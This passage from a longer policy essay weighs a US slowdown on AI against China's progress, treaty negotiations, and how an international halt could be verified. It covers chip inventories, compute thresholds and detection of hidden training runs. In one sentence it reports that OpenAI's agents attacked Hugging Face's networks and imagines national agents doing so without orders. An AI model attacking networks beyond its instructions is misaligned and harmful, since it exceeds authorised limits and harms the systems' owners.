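Even if evaluators and laws solved the problem inside the United States, the argument against stopping alone would still apply between countries. An American slowdown would let China take the lead, just as a pause by Oxbow lets Pell take it. Berkowitz quotes Amodei on this limit: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

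Estimates of the lead range from three to eight months, judging by published models, to Amodei's upper limit of 6 to 12 months.

The American lead over China limits how long the United States can slow down before China catches up. If the lead is *L* months and the United States develops AI at a fraction *s* of China's speed, China closes the gap by 1 − *s* months each month, so the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

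| American speed compared with China's | Lead of 3 months lasts | Lead of 6 months lasts | Lead of 12 months lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full pause) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Pacing uses up the lead more slowly than a pause does, but it delays dangerous AI by the same amount. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. American developers make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they have delayed dangerous AI by six months, as they would have with a six-month pause. The total delay equals *L* in every row. Researchers might use the time better under pacing, since they would keep getting new models to study.

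Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, but by his own estimate of the lead, a slowdown confined to democracies would provide at most about one year, and perhaps half that. Lifland similarly complains that the November essay says little about international coordination and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small.

The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers slow down when they have less to copy, as the follower does in Gan's model. The United States can also slow China directly, which no company can do to a rival. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial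 lead in computing power, thanks largely to American companies, and should not squander it.

If export controls halved China's speed, the United States could turn a six-month lead into a full pause of 12 months before China caught up. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls, and so does Mowshowitz, from what he knows of them. Mowshowitz also thinks the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But controls take time to work. Chinese developers keep the chips they have, buy others through third countries and increasingly make their own, so a government that counted on halving China's speed could have much less time for its slowdown than it planned.

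The other premises also change when the rivals are countries. Among companies, the main fear is that a careless one will lose control of its AI. Amodei also worries about what an authoritarian government would do with AI it fully controls. Someone who shares that worry has a reason to race even if Chinese developers are as careful as American ones. The AI Safety Index suggests that some of them are, since it placed Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI. But if Chinese leaders feel the same about American AI, each side's fear of domination gives the other a reason not to slow down.

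### Whether China would negotiate

Berkowitz wrote in September that "no one in China" was having a moment like the one in Silicon Valley. Olson reported that people generally thought China was unlikely to join any voluntary pause. Neither quotes a Chinese official, and both are better evidence of the mood in the United States than of thinking in Beijing.

China has been willing to talk about AI risk. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, it joined the United States, Britain and others in a declaration warning of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, China's premier proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The most recent step is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei says the White House has established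 with China. The hotline followed talks around a Chinese state visit in September 2026.

None of these steps limits how capable Chinese AI may become. But a hotline could matter more than it seems to. If one country's agents attacked the other's networks without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials would need to explain quickly that it was an accident. Both governments would also learn something about what goes wrong in each other's laboratories if they used the line regularly.

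China has reasons both to accept a deal and to refuse one. A freeze would protect it from an American superintelligence, which it may otherwise have no way to stop. It would also keep China in second place, with far less computing power than the United States. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return, most obviously access to chips. Amodei wants the United States to hold firm on export controls while it seeks an agreement. That preserves the American lead if the talks fail, but it rules out one of the most valuable things America could offer. Negotiators might get around this by letting China buy chips that stay in data centres open to inspectors.

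An alternative is to start with more than two countries. In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute argues, in response to an earlier proposal of Amodei's, that if the risks are as large as he says, governance can't be limited to one coalition of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance in capability, and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would have more legitimacy than a deal between two powers, but it would take longer to create, and only two countries have developers near the frontier.

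### Waiting for China or pausing first

Amodei proposes that democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows, keep their chip advantage, and seek an agreement with China in the meantime. They would slow down further only if China joined and they could verify its compliance. This is a reciprocal commitment between countries, with the usual weakness that each side can wait for the other. It also requires a way to verify compliance that does not exist yet, so a government could support a joint freeze for years without having to carry one out.

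The AI Futures Project's plan reverses the order, with the United States pausing first and then holding talks with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would look for other ways to slow China down.

The option to resume limits the risk. Suppose the American lead is eight months and the pause lasts four. If the talks fail, the United States resumes with a four-month lead and four more months of safety research. If the talks succeed, both countries can spend years on that research. The result is much worse if American officials misjudge the lead or are unwilling to end failing talks.

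Four months is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and even Kennedy's quick test ban followed years of talks. The pause would be much more useful if diplomats had already agreed on most of the text and engineers had tested the inspections. This is a reason to do the preparatory work now, as the employees' letter asked, regardless of the order one prefers for the remaining steps.

Chinese leaders might see an American pause as a sign that the United States was afraid enough to give up something valuable. They might instead suspect a trick, or conclude that America had run into trouble and that this was the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project is betting on the first reaction. A pause would at least answer one natural Chinese suspicion, that talk of AI danger is a way to hold China back while American companies carry on.

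But China would have to be able to verify the pause. METR's staff might reassure OpenAI that Anthropic had paused, but Chinese officials have no reason to trust an American non-profit on a matter of national security. If American companies stopped training models and used the same chips to serve customers, satellite images would show no change. The United States could make its pause convincing by letting Chinese or neutral inspectors into the largest data centres, or by having companies switch some of them off, though either would be far more painful than an announcement.

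The American government is also unlikely to do this soon. The Trump administration has preferred self-policing, and Berkowitz describes Senator Bernie Sanders' push for a mandatory pause as the "more extreme alternative" to what the companies propose. Amodei's order is easier to start, since companies can take the early steps themselves. The AI Futures Project's order has a better chance of producing more than a year of delay, because it makes the agreement with China the main goal and gives up part of the lead to get it. Amodei's order is sensible if alignment needs only a year, but if it needs several, a slowdown within the lead is too short however well the companies manage it.

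### What an international halt would have to verify

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published a draft of the kind of agreement that either order would need. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid dangerous AI research until developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe AI. Much of the draft concerns verification, because the parties would not trust each other.

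The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers would have to declare runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them. To enforce these limits, the parties would move AI chips into registered data centres. Nobody could keep a private cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

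The number 16 makes sense given how long an illegal run would take. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A group that tried this in secret would have plenty of time to be caught or to give up.

Larger hidden stocks are a much greater problem. Suppose a country owns a million such chips and declares 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days and one the size of GPT-4's in about two months. A run of 10²⁷ operations, a plausible size for a frontier model now, would take them eight years. A 99% complete inventory would prevent a secret run at the frontier but would be far too incomplete to enforce the draft's limit.

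Inspectors could start the inventory at the chip factories. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Monitors at the factories could count new chips and follow them to their data centres. To count chips already sold, inspectors would have to compare sales records, customs data and electricity use, then visit sites. Smuggled chips would be missing from some of these records. China also makes its own AI chips, so its government would have to admit monitors to Chinese factories, and it would probably regard that as a serious concession.

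Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would still have to confirm that none of the millions running legal models for customers were being used to train a new one. Pretraining is the easier kind of training to recognise because thousands of chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, or rerun random samples of a data centre's work to check that it matches what the operator declared. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends most of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks much like answering customers' questions, and only occasionally updates its weights.

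Inspectors would have to do all this without learning the other country's secrets, such as a model's weights or the questions its army asks the model. Each side would fear that the other's inspectors were spies, and some probably would be. Arms-control negotiators have faced this problem with nuclear warheads, and their usual answer is equipment that both sides have examined and that shows only whether a rule has been kept.

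Research would be the hardest thing to check, because a small team can do it with few chips. Scher and colleagues combine legal bans with several kinds of monitoring, including protection for whistleblowers, which is important because a secret project needs its researchers to stay silent. Without some control over research, the limit on training would soon become ineffective. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers make their methods three times as efficient. After three such years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ do today, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If AI is doubling the speed of research, the same gain could take a year and a half.
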